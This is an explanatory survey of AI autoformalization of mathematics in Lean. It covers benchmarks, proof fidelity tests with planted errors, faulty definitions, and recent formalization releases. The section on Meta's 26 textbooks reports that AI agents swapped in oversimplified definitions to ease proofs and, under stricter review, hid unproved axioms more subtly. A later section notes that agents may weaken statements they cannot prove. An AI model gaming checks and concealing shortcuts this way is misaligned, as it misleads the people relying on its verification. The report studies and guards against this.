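MiniF2F is close to saturated as a translation test. In 2025, experts accepted 90.6% of the test translations by Kimina-Autoformalizer, a small specialized model that had up to 128 attempts per problem to produce a translation that compiled. That left 23 problems without an accepted translation, fewer than the expected number of faulty reference translations in the test half.

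ProofNet# is probably close to saturated for models as strong as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which made few confirmed translation errors on the 227 textbook statements of similar difficulty. It appears to leave more room for improvement because DeepSeek V4-Pro, a different model, reached 70.4% on its test half with error messages and retries.

The difficulty of the research-level sets is harder to judge. The best model in *RLMEval* proved 10.3% of the theorems in 2025, but that result predates the current generation of agents. AutoformBench is new, but parts of it are already too easy. GPT-6 Astra solved every task from 12 of the 24 sources. Of the 60 tasks it failed, 16 come from a single course on elliptic curves.

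## What an accepted formal proof says about the original argument

In AutoformBench, Claude Opus 5 proved almost as many theorems without the textbook's proofs as with them. A formal proof that Lean accepts may therefore use little of the written proof that came with the theorem. This matters if the goal is to check the written proof, but not if it is only to find out whether the theorem is true.

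Suppose people have already confirmed that the formal theorem is faithful to the original statement, and a model has to translate the written proof. Bastounis and colleagues describe the usual procedure as a repair loop, in which the model uses the written proof as a guide and revises a formal proof until Lean accepts it. Lean never receives the written proof, so the model can correct, replace or ignore it.

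If the written proof contains a false step, a faithful translation can't compile, so the loop can succeed only if the model departs from the text. Suppose a model finds an accepted proof for 90% of true theorems when the written proof is right and for 80% when it is wrong. If half of the written proofs are right, only 53% of those that lead to an accepted formal proof are right. A better prover depends less on the text, so its accepted proofs are even weaker evidence that the written proofs are right.

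Translating the accepted proof back into English doesn't solve the problem. Bastounis and colleagues point out that someone would still have to check that the English matches the Lean code and that its reasoning matches the original argument.

### A wrong proof and a right one

Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra Ultra a wrong proof that $p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative for $x \ge -1$. The proof factors $p(x)$ as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ and claims that both factors are nonnegative. The factorization is false, since $p(0) = 1$ but the product at 0 is $-1$. The claim about the factors is also false, since $x - 1$ is negative for $x < 1$.

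The theorem itself is true, and the model returned a Lean proof with the correct factorization. Such a proof can look like this:

```lean
theorem cubic_nonneg (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) :
    0 ≤ x ^ 3 - x ^ 2 - x + 1 := by
  have hfac : x ^ 3 - x ^ 2 - x + 1 = (x - 1) ^ 2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [hfac]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg (x - 1)) (by linarith)
```

A faithful translation would have `(x - 1) * (x + 1) ^ 2` in the third line. Lean would reject that line, and the error message would show the reader where the mistake is. The corrected version compiles, so the reader gets no error pointing to the mistake in the original argument.

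In their other small example, the written proof is correct. It shows that $\operatorname{tr}(A^2) \ge 0$ for a real symmetric matrix $A$, where the trace $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. The proof changes to a basis in which $A$ is diagonal, so that the trace becomes the sum of the squared eigenvalues. The model skipped the change of basis and used the symmetry of $A$ directly:

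$$\operatorname{tr}(A^2) = \sum_{i,j} a_{ij}a_{ji} = \sum_{i,j} a_{ij}^2 \ge 0.$$

The matrix with rows $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 1)$ has eigenvalues 3 and $-1$, and the written proof adds their squares to get $9 + 1 = 10$. The Lean proof gets 10 by computing $1 + 4 + 4 + 1$. Both arguments are valid, but Lean has not checked anything about diagonalization.

In both cases, the user asked for a Lean version of the argument that compiles. For the false factorization, no output could both follow the argument and compile, and the model produced one that compiled but did not follow the argument.

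### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of viscous fluids. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to these equations can break down in finite time, which settles a Millennium Prize problem. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, notes that OpenAI posted a Lean proof alongside the 166-page paper and that verifying the proof in Lean took 17 hours. The main Lean theorem is that, for fluids that fill all of space and have any positive viscosity, there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth external force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts forever.

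The code in OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler* is described as formalizing "the results presented in" the company's papers. Bastounis and colleagues examined whether it also formalizes the intermediate results. They asked GPT-6 Astra Ultra to look for discrepancies, then worked through two of them in detail.

One is in Lemma 8.6, which concerns smooth functions $F$ of two variables that repeat with period 1 in each and have average 0. Let $\varphi$ be the solution with average 0 of

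$$(\sqrt2 - 1)\,\partial_{1}\varphi + \partial_{2}\varphi = F,$$

and let $\lVert G\rVert_r$ be the largest absolute value that $G$ or any of its derivatives up to order $r$ takes. The paper and the closest Lean theorem bound $\varphi$ as follows, once the notation is the same:

$$\text{Paper: } \lVert\varphi\rVert_m \le C_m \lVert F\rVert_{m+4} \qquad\qquad \text{Lean: } \lVert\varphi\rVert_m \le K_m \lVert F\rVert_{m+5}$$

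The Lean bound is weaker than the paper's bound and does not imply it. The paper's bound implies the Lean bound, because allowing more derivatives can only make the right-hand side larger.

The difference comes from the proofs. Both split $F$ into waves with frequencies $k$. Solving the equation multiplies the wave at frequency $k$ by at most a constant times $1 + |k|$, and taking $m$ derivatives multiplies it by at most a constant times $(1+|k|)^m$. If $F$ has $m+4$ bounded derivatives, its own wave at that frequency has size at most a constant times $(1+|k|)^{-(m+4)}$. Altogether this gives

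$$(1+|k|)^m\,(1+|k|)\,(1+|k|)^{-(m+4)} = (1+|k|)^{-3},$$

which has a finite sum over all frequencies in two dimensions. The Lean proof uses a general-purpose lemma that sums the power $-4$ instead, and this takes one more derivative. Other Lean theorems in the code have the same $m+5$.

This calculation also shows that the paper's estimate is correct, so the mismatch is not a mathematical error. The extra derivative matters little because $F$ has derivatives of every order. But a reader who needs the four-derivative estimate can't cite the Lean code for it.

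The other discrepancy goes deeper. The paper proves that two solutions of a certain problem must coincide by showing that the difference $w$ of their velocities is 0. One step bounds an integral that involves $w$ and the difference $\pi$ of the pressures. Here $\chi_R$ is a smooth function that equals 1 on the ball of radius $R$ and vanishes far outside it, $B_R$ measures the size of $w$ near that ball, and $A_R$ measures the size of its gradient there. For $R \ge 1$, the two bounds on $\left|\int \pi\, w\cdot\nabla\chi_R\right|$ are

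$$\text{Paper: } \frac{C}{R}\left[(1+B_R)\sqrt{B_R} + \left(\frac{B_R}{R}\right)^{3/4}\right]$$

$$\text{Lean: } \frac{C}{R}\left[\left(1+\sqrt{B_R}\right)\left(A_R+\frac{1}{R}\right) + \left(\frac{B_R}{R}\right)^{3/4}\right]$$

The last terms agree, but only the Lean bound contains $A_R$. The paper relies on a published theorem about the Riesz transforms, the operators that connect pressure to velocity. The Lean proof splits the integral differently and needs only a special case of that theorem, which is easy to prove directly, but it introduces a derivative of $w$, which is where $A_R$ comes from. The Lean result is stronger in one respect, since it holds at every time and the paper's holds at almost every time.

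Given that $w = 0$, the paper's inequality reduces to $0 \le 0$, which is true. But the paper uses the inequality to prove that $w = 0$, so its proof needs a valid derivation of the inequality, and Lean did not check the paper's derivation.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code proves the theorem, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. They conclude that the paper needs the same peer review as any other, because its lemmas could contain errors that the Lean proof avoids. Reed (2026), in a news article for El-Balad.com, presents the extra derivative as a proof error, which the evidence does not establish.

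Comparing a paper with its code is slow because the two need not correspond lemma by lemma, and someone has to decide which Lean theorem matches each written one. Even a good match may be irrelevant. For example, the code contains another version of the pressure bound that Lean verifies but that the main theorem apparently never uses.

### Draft, Sketch, and Prove

An early system for translating written proofs already showed the same behavior. Jiang, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, worked in Isabelle with the problems in MiniF2F, whose formal statements people had written. Their method has three stages:

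1. A person or a language model drafts a proof in ordinary language.
2. Codex, an OpenAI programming model, turns the draft into a formal sketch, which states the main steps but leaves their proofs open.
3. Isabelle's automatic tools try to fill each gap.

One of their examples is the inequality $10a \le 28a^2 + 1$. The written proof starts from $(a - 5/28)^2 \ge 0$, expands the square, multiplies by 28 and uses $25/28 < 1$. A shortened version of the sketch looks like this, with `sorry` marking the gaps:

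```isabelle
lemma quadratic_bound:
  fixes a :: real
  shows "10 * a ≤ 28 * a^2 + 1"
proof -
  have c1: "0 ≤ a^2 - 10/28 * a + (5/28)^2" sorry
  have c2: "0 ≤ 28 * a^2 - 10 * a + 25/28" using c1 sorry
  show ?thesis using c2 sorry
qed
```

Isabelle's tools alone proved 20.9% of the test problems. They proved 39.3% with sketches based on human proofs and 38.9% with sketches based on drafts by Google's Minerva. With sketches that the model wrote without any draft, they proved 34.0%, so most of the gain came from breaking the problem into steps rather than from the written argument.

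Jiang and colleagues then read 50 of Minerva's drafts that had led to accepted formal proofs. Of these, 29 were entirely correct, 16 contained a clearly wrong step, and five were nonsense that restated the conclusion. For 13 of the 21 bad drafts, the system had made little use of the draft, and the automatic tools had found a proof without it. For the other eight, Codex had left out the errors or corrected them.

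They also tried discarding problems that the automatic tools could solve without a sketch. Of the 27 drafts that remained, 21 (78%) were correct, compared with 58% before filtering. An accepted proof is better evidence for the draft when the prover could not have found a proof without it. This filter would be less useful today because strong provers can solve most problems at this level without help.

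### One lemma for each step

*ProofFlow* (Cabral, Do and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, tries to stop the prover from replacing the written argument with a different one. It first uses a language model to turn the written proof into a graph, where each step is a node with arrows from the earlier steps and assumptions it relies on. A second model then formalizes each step as a separate Lean lemma whose only hypotheses are the ones the graph lists for that step, and a prover tries to prove each lemma.

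The false factorization becomes a lemma of its own:

```lean
lemma step_one (x : ℝ) :
    x ^ 3 - x ^ 2 - x + 1 = (x - 1) * (x + 1) ^ 2 := by
  sorry
```

The prover has to prove this equation, so it can't avoid the problem by finding a better proof of the main theorem. If the prover fails, ProofFlow has it try to prove the negation, which is possible here because the equation fails at $x = 0$. If a language model has rated the lemma a faithful translation of the step, ProofFlow then reports a fault in the written proof.

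The restriction on hypotheses matters even when every step is true. One written proof shows that $n^2$ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 8 if $n = 2k+1$. It expands $n^2$ as $4k^2 + 4k + 1$, rewrites this as $4k(k+1) + 1$, and continues from there. When the prover had access to all earlier steps, it used the expanded form instead of the rewritten one.

To measure fidelity, Cabral and colleagues define ProofScore for a proof with $n$ steps as

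$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i\,c_i\,d_i.$$

For each step $i$, a language model assigns a faithfulness score $f_i$ between 0 and 1, using a method adapted from LeanScorer. The value $c_i$ is 1 if Lean accepts the step with its proof, and $d_i$ is 1 if the step relies on the right earlier ones. Otherwise, these values are 0. A step scores 0 if any of the three values is 0. Suppose a proof has four steps, of which one is perfect, one has $f_i = 0.8$ and $c_i = d_i = 1$, one has no accepted proof, and one uses the wrong premises. Its score is $(1 + 0.8 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.45$.

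The benchmark has 184 undergraduate theorems with written proofs and graphs that people checked. Each stage could make up to five attempts to correct its errors:

| Method | ProofScore | Proofs accepted in full |
|---|---|---|
| ProofFlow | 0.545 | 37.5% |
| ProofFlow, all earlier steps available | 0.417 | 35.3% |
| Whole proof translated at once | 0.123 | 14.1% |
| One step at a time, without lemmas | 0.072 | 0.5% |

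The scores overstate ProofFlow's advantage. The full version automatically gets $d_i = 1$ for every step because it follows its own graph, so part of its lead over the second row comes from how the score is defined. It also gets credit for individual steps, while a whole-proof translation gets 0 if Lean rejects any of it. The last column is a fairer comparison, although the methods ran on different models.

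Most of ProofFlow's failures were translation errors. Of its 1,737 steps, 53.3% succeeded, 38.9% failed because the formal version was wrong or did not compile, and 5.6% had neither a proof nor a disproof. ProofFlow attributes the remaining 2.2%, or about 38 steps, to errors in the written proof. One of these was a real algebraic error, an equation whose left side is three times its right side. In another, "we get" introduces an equation in $r$ that holds only for particular values. A reader would understand the equation as a condition on $r$, but it is false as a lemma about every $r$. A refuted step is therefore a reason to check the text, but it does not prove that the text contains a mistake.

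### Planting errors in the proof

Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, test fidelity more directly, by changing the source and looking for the change in the output. They took problems with written proofs from MiniF2F and MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and made 2,637 small edits. Each edit changed a number, reversed a symbol such as $\le$ or $+$, or deleted the reason for a step but kept its result.

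Suppose a proof says "from $2x + 3 = 17$ we get $2x = 14$, so $x = 7$", and the edit changes 14 to 16. A faithful translation contains `2 * x = 16`, even though Lean will reject the proof. If the output contains 14, the model has reverted the edit. If the edit instead removes the reason for a step, a faithful translation leaves the gap open or assumes the result, and a model that supplies its own proof has reverted the edit.

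A language model labeled the outputs, and in a manual check of 150 labels only two looked wrong. The table shows how often seven models followed the edits on MiniF2F, as a share of the outputs in which the judge could tell:

| Model | Number in statement | Number in proof | Symbol in proof | Deleted reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 22.8% | 4.1% | 8.3% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 66.3% | 8.3% | 7.9% | 25.0% |
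| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 58.9% | 10.1% | 2.6% | 37.1% |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B | 75.0% | 5.3% | 8.3% | 18.5% |
| Kimina-Prover-RL-1.7B | 82.9% | 7.3% | 3.6% | 42.6% |
| ProofBridge | 78.6% | 39.4% | 44.9% | 13.6% |
| ProofFlow | 52.8% | 32.6% | 27.0% | 28.6% |

Every model reproduced a changed number far more often when the change was in the statement than when it was in the proof. The two systems built for translating proofs did much better than the others on numbers and symbols, but still reverted most edits to the proof. When one edited text said to rewrite 4 as $5^2$, ProofBridge wrote `4 = 2 ^ 2`. The smallest Kimina model's 42.6% for deleted reasons is misleading because many of its outputs contained no proof. Without those outputs, the figure is 12.9%.

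Many outputs contain neither the old value nor the new one, often because a single automatic tactic does the whole proof. These outputs don't reflect the written argument either. Across all outputs, ProofFlow followed 26% of the changed numbers in proofs, ProofBridge 23% and Gemini 1%.

The prompt probably explains some of the reverted edits, because it asked for Lean code that compiles. A faithful copy of a false step does not compile, so the models had to choose between the two instructions, as GPT-6 Astra Ultra did with the factorization. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that results might improve with prompts or training that reward keeping errors visible. They also treat deleted reasons strictly. Every written proof omits some details, but they count a one-line tactic that fills a gap as a reversal even if a mathematician would consider the gap routine.

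They also had language models reword each theorem and its proof in four ways without changing the meaning. The share of translations that were correct in every respect varied with the wording. For Gemini on MiniF2F, it ranged from 17.2% to 22.5%. Most of this variation is chance. Two ProofBridge outputs for the same text disagreed on correctness 18.4% of the time, compared with 20.1% for outputs for different wordings of the same problem.

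### When the argument matters

An accepted proof of a faithful formal statement shows that the theorem is true, whether or not the model followed the original argument. Mathematicians already rely on this. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Tristan Buckmaster published three Lean-verified results on related equations but held back a fourth because its verification was not finished.

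Checking a paper requires more, because mathematicians reuse its lemmas and methods as well as its main theorem. If people confirm that each formal lemma matches the written one, Lean can establish that the lemmas are true, even if its proofs differ from the printed ones. For Lemma 8.6, someone would need to add the four-derivative bound as a separate goal. Proving the formal lemmas would still not check the printed proofs, and a reader who wants to adapt a method needs those proofs to be right. Bastounis and colleagues add that wrong written proofs can mislead future AI systems trained on them.

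A student's grade depends almost entirely on the argument, since the teacher already knows the theorem is true. A loop that stops at the first accepted proof would give full marks for the false factorization. Failing every student whose proof the system can't complete would be just as unfair, because ProofFlow completed only 37.5% of its benchmark proofs even though most of the benchmark proofs were presumably correct. A refuted step is more useful, because a teacher can compare that one lemma with the student's sentence.

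## Checking the definitions behind research-level theorems

Research papers often use concepts that Mathlib doesn't have, so someone, increasingly an AI agent, has to define them in Lean first. A mistake in one of those definitions changes what the theorem means, so the theorem can be wrong even when its last line is short and correct.

A small example shows the effect. A perfect number equals the sum of its divisors other than itself, as in $6 = 1 + 2 + 3$. Whether an odd number can be perfect is a famously hard question. Here is an attempt to state that none can:

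```lean
def divisorSum (n : ℕ) : ℕ :=
  ∑ d ∈ (Finset.range (n + 1)).filter (· ∣ n), d
def IsPerfect (n : ℕ) : Prop := divisorSum n = n
def NoOddPerfect : Prop := ∀ n, 1 < n → n % 2 = 1 → ¬ IsPerfect n
```

The mistake is in the second line. `Finset.range (n + 1)` contains the numbers from 0 to $n$, so the sum includes $n$. For $n > 1$ the sum is then at least $n + 1$, because 1 and $n$ both divide $n$. No number above 1 counts as perfect, not even 6, so the hard question becomes easy. Changing `n + 1` to `n` fixes the definition.

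Lean would reject the proof of a false lemma, but a definition has no proof to check. *FormalTCS* (2026) found that, for theoretical computer science papers, translated statements needed expert correction more often than generated proofs did.

### Statements that run to thousands of lines

Kevin Buzzard gives two much larger examples in the Xena Project post of November 2026. One is the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in algebraic geometry. The Lean statement proposed for the Formal Conjectures collection relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The other is the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups, into several infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups.

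The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's statement is in Tau Ceti, a Lean library that AI agents write, and the file imports over 250,000 lines from that library. About 5,600 of those lines are crucial because they contain the definitions, including those of most of the sporadic groups. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic group definitions carefully, and he considers the existence of Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

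The strength of that evidence depends on the kind of mistake. If the definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, accidentally described some other group, the real Monster would be missing from the list. The statement "every finite simple group is on the list" would then be false, and no proof of it would compile. Definitions of sporadic groups are intricate, and most mistakes in them would probably have this effect.

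However, the theorem could still be proved if the list were too long. For example, it would be trivial if the definition of one family accidentally admitted every finite group. Also proving that every group on the list is simple would rule out that mistake, but not a family defined as "all finite simple groups", which would make both directions trivial. Someone therefore still has to read the definitions, although the proof narrows down which mistakes to look for. The Hodge conjecture has no proof, so there isn't even this evidence that its 10,000 lines are correct.

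### OpenAI's release of 722 papers

Buzzard's post lists four questions to ask about a Lean repository, especially one written by an AI system. The first two are whether the Lean statement matches the informal one and whether the code compiles. Compiling the code can be difficult in practice. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory on Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Buzzard declined to vouch for the code until Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

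A successful build is not enough either. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* explains that the project's main file has to import the file with the proof, or a normal build may never check it. The proof must also use only Lean's standard axioms.

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 shows why the first check should be whether the Lean statement matches the paper's theorem. The company published 722 mathematics papers, and its models had worked on each result for an average of three hours, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code. For around 38 of them, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem and so does not prove it.

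OpenAI never claimed that it did. The company had only supplied Lean code with the papers, and Buzzard's impression is that it published while some formalizations were incomplete. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a commutative algebra question from 1960, with no restriction on dimension or characteristic, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. On Mastodon, the mathematician theHigherGeometer (2026) says the paper on the homotopy hypothesis is probably another case.

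A missing main theorem is fairly easy to notice, but subtler differences take longer to find, and few people had looked for them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count by problem instead of by paper and find that 42% of 372 problems came with a complete Lean proof. Four days after the release, they wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the originals. A month later, Buzzard wrote that people had still not run all the tests on many of the papers, but he saw no reason to expect failures.

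### Meta's 26 textbooks

Meta's textbook project left even more of the definitions to AI agents. *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoformBot, which runs many copies of a language model, mainly Claude Opus 4.6, on shared code. One agent divides a book into tasks, and others write the Lean code, review it and learn from failures. The system spent about a week on each of 26 open-access textbooks, with little or no human involvement, and produced more than 45,000 Lean declarations. By its own evaluation, it formalized 2,855 of the 4,007 statements in the books, or 71%.

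Results varied widely by subject. The last column is the book's total lines of code divided by the number of statements formalized:

| Book | Formalized | Share | Lines per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real Analysis | 175 of 177 | 98.9% | 13 |
| Number Theory I | 460 of 576 | 79.9% | 119 |
| Algebraic Geometry I | 112 of 186 | 60.2% | 245 |
| Lie Groups | 74 of 185 | 40.0% | 684 |

Real analysis needed little new code, presumably because Mathlib already covers it well. The books that needed the most new code per statement probably also have the most new definitions to check.

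In some of those definitions, agents replaced a difficult concept, such as a manifold (a space that looks flat at small scales), with an oversimplified version, and the mistake affected many statements that depended on it. Agents that have to finish a proof have an incentive to do this because a wrong definition can make the proof much easier, as it does for `NoOddPerfect`. Stricter review reduced the cheating, but the agents then hid unproved axioms in subtler ways.

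To detect such problems, a program maps the dependencies between declarations, and three language models grade each statement using the map. Human experts inspected only one book and agreed with the grades, so the 71% depends mostly on the models' judgment. The count also includes theorems that rely on another textbook statement whose proof is missing, since only the unproved statement counts as a failure.

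### Objections from the Lean community

Seven prominent members of the Lean community welcome large-scale formalization but object to doing it as fast as possible. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, argue that when nobody doubts a theorem, a formal proof is valuable only if people can use it to do more mathematics. Their example is the code that Math, Inc. produced in February 2026 for Maryna Viazovska's sphere-packing results. The mathematicians already working on the 8-dimensional case found it easier to start again, still with help from AI, than to clean up the code. The seven consider a bad formalization of existing results "worse than no formalization at all".

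Baez (2026) points in *AI and formalization* to a discussion of companies that formalize famous results in ways people can't easily understand, while depriving mathematicians of the credit for being first.

Buzzard (2026) does not reject badly written code outright. In *sloplib*, a February discussion, he reports that most maintainers are "kind of horrified" by the idea of AI writing Mathlib, but asks what exactly the problem is. His project on Fermat's Last Theorem needs many facts about elliptic curves, and AI tools could perhaps supply them sooner, though with proofs ten times as long as necessary.

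Rammal and colleagues had conceded part of the criticism in May. They rate their code below that of human experts and acknowledge that they formalized each book in isolation, without the planning needed to fit it to Mathlib. If two books define the same concept differently, a theorem about one version does not apply to the other until someone proves that the definitions agree. Slides from Meta (2026) list next steps that include turning the code into reusable libraries and working with Lean experts on faithfulness and cheating. Mathematicians wrote and audited the target statements for AutoformBench, Meta's later benchmark.

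### Freezing statements before the proofs

An agent that can't prove a theorem may weaken the statement instead. Scott Armstrong, a mathematician at the Sorbonne, prevents this by fixing the important statements before the proofs begin. Armstrong (2026), in *Autoformalization is now very easy*, describes how to formalize a research paper this way with ordinary subscriptions to Claude and ChatGPT:

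1. A coordinating agent maps the proof as a graph, with a node for each statement and arrows for the implications between them.
2. Agents write the main theorems and the key propositions and lemmas in Lean, and freeze them so that no agent can change them.
3. Cheap models write most of the proofs. They get about 80% right, and stronger models repair the rest.

A 145-page paper took about 36 hours and 270,000 lines of Lean.

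*Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI* (2026) adds that the paper's author approves the key statements before the proof work starts. Agents also audit each statement premise by premise, and must trace every hypothesis to the paper's text, to the type setup, or to a correction the author approved. An agent auditing `NoOddPerfect` this way would question `1 < n`, which is not in the sentence "No odd number is perfect." It would find the real mistake only if it also audited the definition of `divisorSum`.

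The author has to read the frozen statements and the definitions they rely on, because freezing preserves any mistake the author misses. Early approval can also waste effort, since the agents may later change or discard statements that people have already read. Reading the statements only after the proofs are finished avoids this.

*From Lecture Notes to Lean* (2026) formalizes a probability textbook. In its workflow, a reviewer's approval expires when anyone changes the source passage, the Lean statement, or a relevant helper or library interface. Reviewers also look for helper lemmas that assume the hard part of a theorem instead of proving it.

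Outside reviewers can do some of the checking. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a catalogue of problems in numerical linear algebra in which two people other than the author must approve each Lean statement before anyone writes the Lean proof. The catalogue also stores a digital fingerprint of each statement, so that any later change is detectable.

### Asking the author what a statement means

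A reviewer can compare a formal statement with a paper, but only the paper's author knows what an ambiguous sentence was supposed to mean. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a system that asks the author about such sentences. One agent divides the paper into definitions, assumptions and results. Another checks each one for ambiguity and errors before any Lean code exists. If the context makes the meaning clear, this agent records the most plausible reading as an explicit assumption that the author can edit. Otherwise, it stops and asks the author in ordinary mathematical language.

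The developers tried the system on their own paper about the effects of a treatment under extreme conditions. The agent recorded 94 interpretations of the paper, such as that an inequality holds for both treatments. While writing the Lean statements, it also raised four questions that only the authors could settle, including whether a constant may depend on the sample size.

Five of the paper's seven results were false as printed. One was a formula for the treatment's effect when an unobserved disturbance is very large. The agent found a counterexample in which the treatment's effect grows with the disturbance for the half of the people who receive it, but would stay close to 1 for the other half. The formula uses only the outcomes of people who received the treatment, so it gives $3/2$ instead of the true value, $3/4$.

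A false theorem can usually be repaired in several ways, and the smallest change may remove the part that matters most to the author. The system therefore needs the author's approval for any repair that substantially changes a main result. Here the authors kept the formula and added four conditions. After the repairs, Lean accepted proofs of all seven results.

The author still has to check the recorded interpretations, because the agent can be confident about a wrong one. The final report links each Lean declaration to the sentence it formalizes, which makes the two easier to compare, but the author needs some ability to read Lean. Liehr and colleagues taught this skill in their research community with a game. A language model translated a theorem twice, once correctly and once with a subtle error, and the players had to find the error.

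### What comparator leaves open

The `comparator` tool from the first section checks that a submitted proof establishes the agreed statement, with the same definitions. If the agreed file contains the faulty `divisorSum`, a proof of `NoOddPerfect` still passes. The tool only prevents later changes, so people have to check the agreed file, including the definitions it uses.

Some challenges also leave a definition for the solver to fill in, and this creates another loophole. Suppose that a challenge asks whether `NoOddPerfect` is true and leaves `Answer` open. The intended reply is `True` or `False`, but a solver could submit this:

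```lean
def Answer : Prop := NoOddPerfect
theorem answer_correct : Answer ↔ NoOddPerfect := Iff.rfl
```

The reply is useless even though the theorem is correct, so the tool's documentation on Lean's package index requires an additional check, possibly by a person, of every definition that a solver fills in.

Palomar, a registry of Lean proofs that opened in August 2026, adds a language model's review of whether the formal statement fairly represents the informal one. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* notes that this review does not count as expert review under the registry's policy.

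### Reusing and testing definitions

The surest way to reduce the reading is to use definitions that people have already reviewed. Mathlib has one for perfect numbers, so the example needs only one line:

```lean
def NoOddPerfect' : Prop := ∀ n : ℕ, n % 2 = 1 → ¬ n.Perfect
```

When a theorem statement uses an existing Mathlib definition, a reader still has to check that the definition is the intended one and that its default values cause no trouble. Lean's public leaderboard for AI provers gives preference to problems that need mostly existing Mathlib definitions and perhaps a page of additional setup.

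When Mathlib lacks a concept, developers can test the new definition on facts that mathematicians already know. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, whose system ranks candidate definitions partly by such facts, compare this to the unit tests that programmers write for small parts of a program. For perfect numbers, a suitable test is

```lean
example : divisorSum 6 = 6 := by decide
```

With the faulty definition the sum is 12, so the test fails. A test that 7 is not perfect would pass with either definition, so someone has to choose tests that would expose likely mistakes.

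Their system also takes results from earlier papers as axioms, each with a citation. Readers need to compare these axioms with the cited theorems, because a false axiom would make every proof that depends on it worthless. Human experts reviewed the seven papers the group formalized. Two of the formalizations needed no such axioms.

Larger AI-written libraries could eventually make more concepts available for reuse. Axiom Math's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* presents 16 million lines of code that cover a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. Permanent tags link every declaration to the original text, so readers can find the passage to compare a definition with. Anyone who imports a definition still needs to check it unless someone has already made that comparison. Tau Ceti treats AI-written definitions as untrusted at first. Confidence in them grows as reviewers try to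 find faults and as later results build on them.

### Whether OpenAI solved the right Navier–Stokes problem

People can also disagree about a theorem whose formal statement matches the official wording. The dispute over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, for example, concerns the external force that the theorem allows. This is separate from the lemma-level mismatches that Bastounis and colleagues found in the code.

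Charles Fefferman wrote the official statement of the prize problem in 2000. It offers several ways to win, and option C is to show that solutions can break down when an external force acts on the fluid. To see how this differs from the question without a force, let $S(u_0, f)$ mean that a fluid with starting velocity $u_0$ and external force $f$ has a smooth solution of bounded energy that lasts forever. The two claims are then

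$$\text{With a force: } \exists u_0\,\exists f\ \neg S(u_0, f) \qquad\qquad \text{Without a force: } \exists u_0\ \neg S(u_0, 0)$$

The second claim implies the first, since one can take $f = 0$, but not the other way around. OpenAI therefore proved the weaker claim. Option C requires exactly this claim, so it is not a mistranslation.

Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (*Scientific American*, September 2026) that most experts had the version without a force in mind. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago accepts that OpenAI settled the prize problem, but says that "the most important problem is unsolved". Diego Córdoba, whose work with Luis Martínez-Zoroa had laid out a method for building such a force, defends including one because every known fluid is subject to a force. But the force in OpenAI's proof is highly contrived and unlike anything in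 nature.

Less than two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol released a paper that bears on the dispute. As Armstrong summarizes it, OpenAI's breakdown cannot occur with an analytic force, one that a power series describes near every point. A force of zero is analytic, so OpenAI's construction cannot settle the question for the case with no force. Armstrong and collaborators formalized this paper too, in one or two days.

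The result leaves open whether solutions can break down in some other way without a force. Howlett reports that researchers now take seriously the possibility, which few had considered before, that the equations break down only when an external force acts on the fluid.
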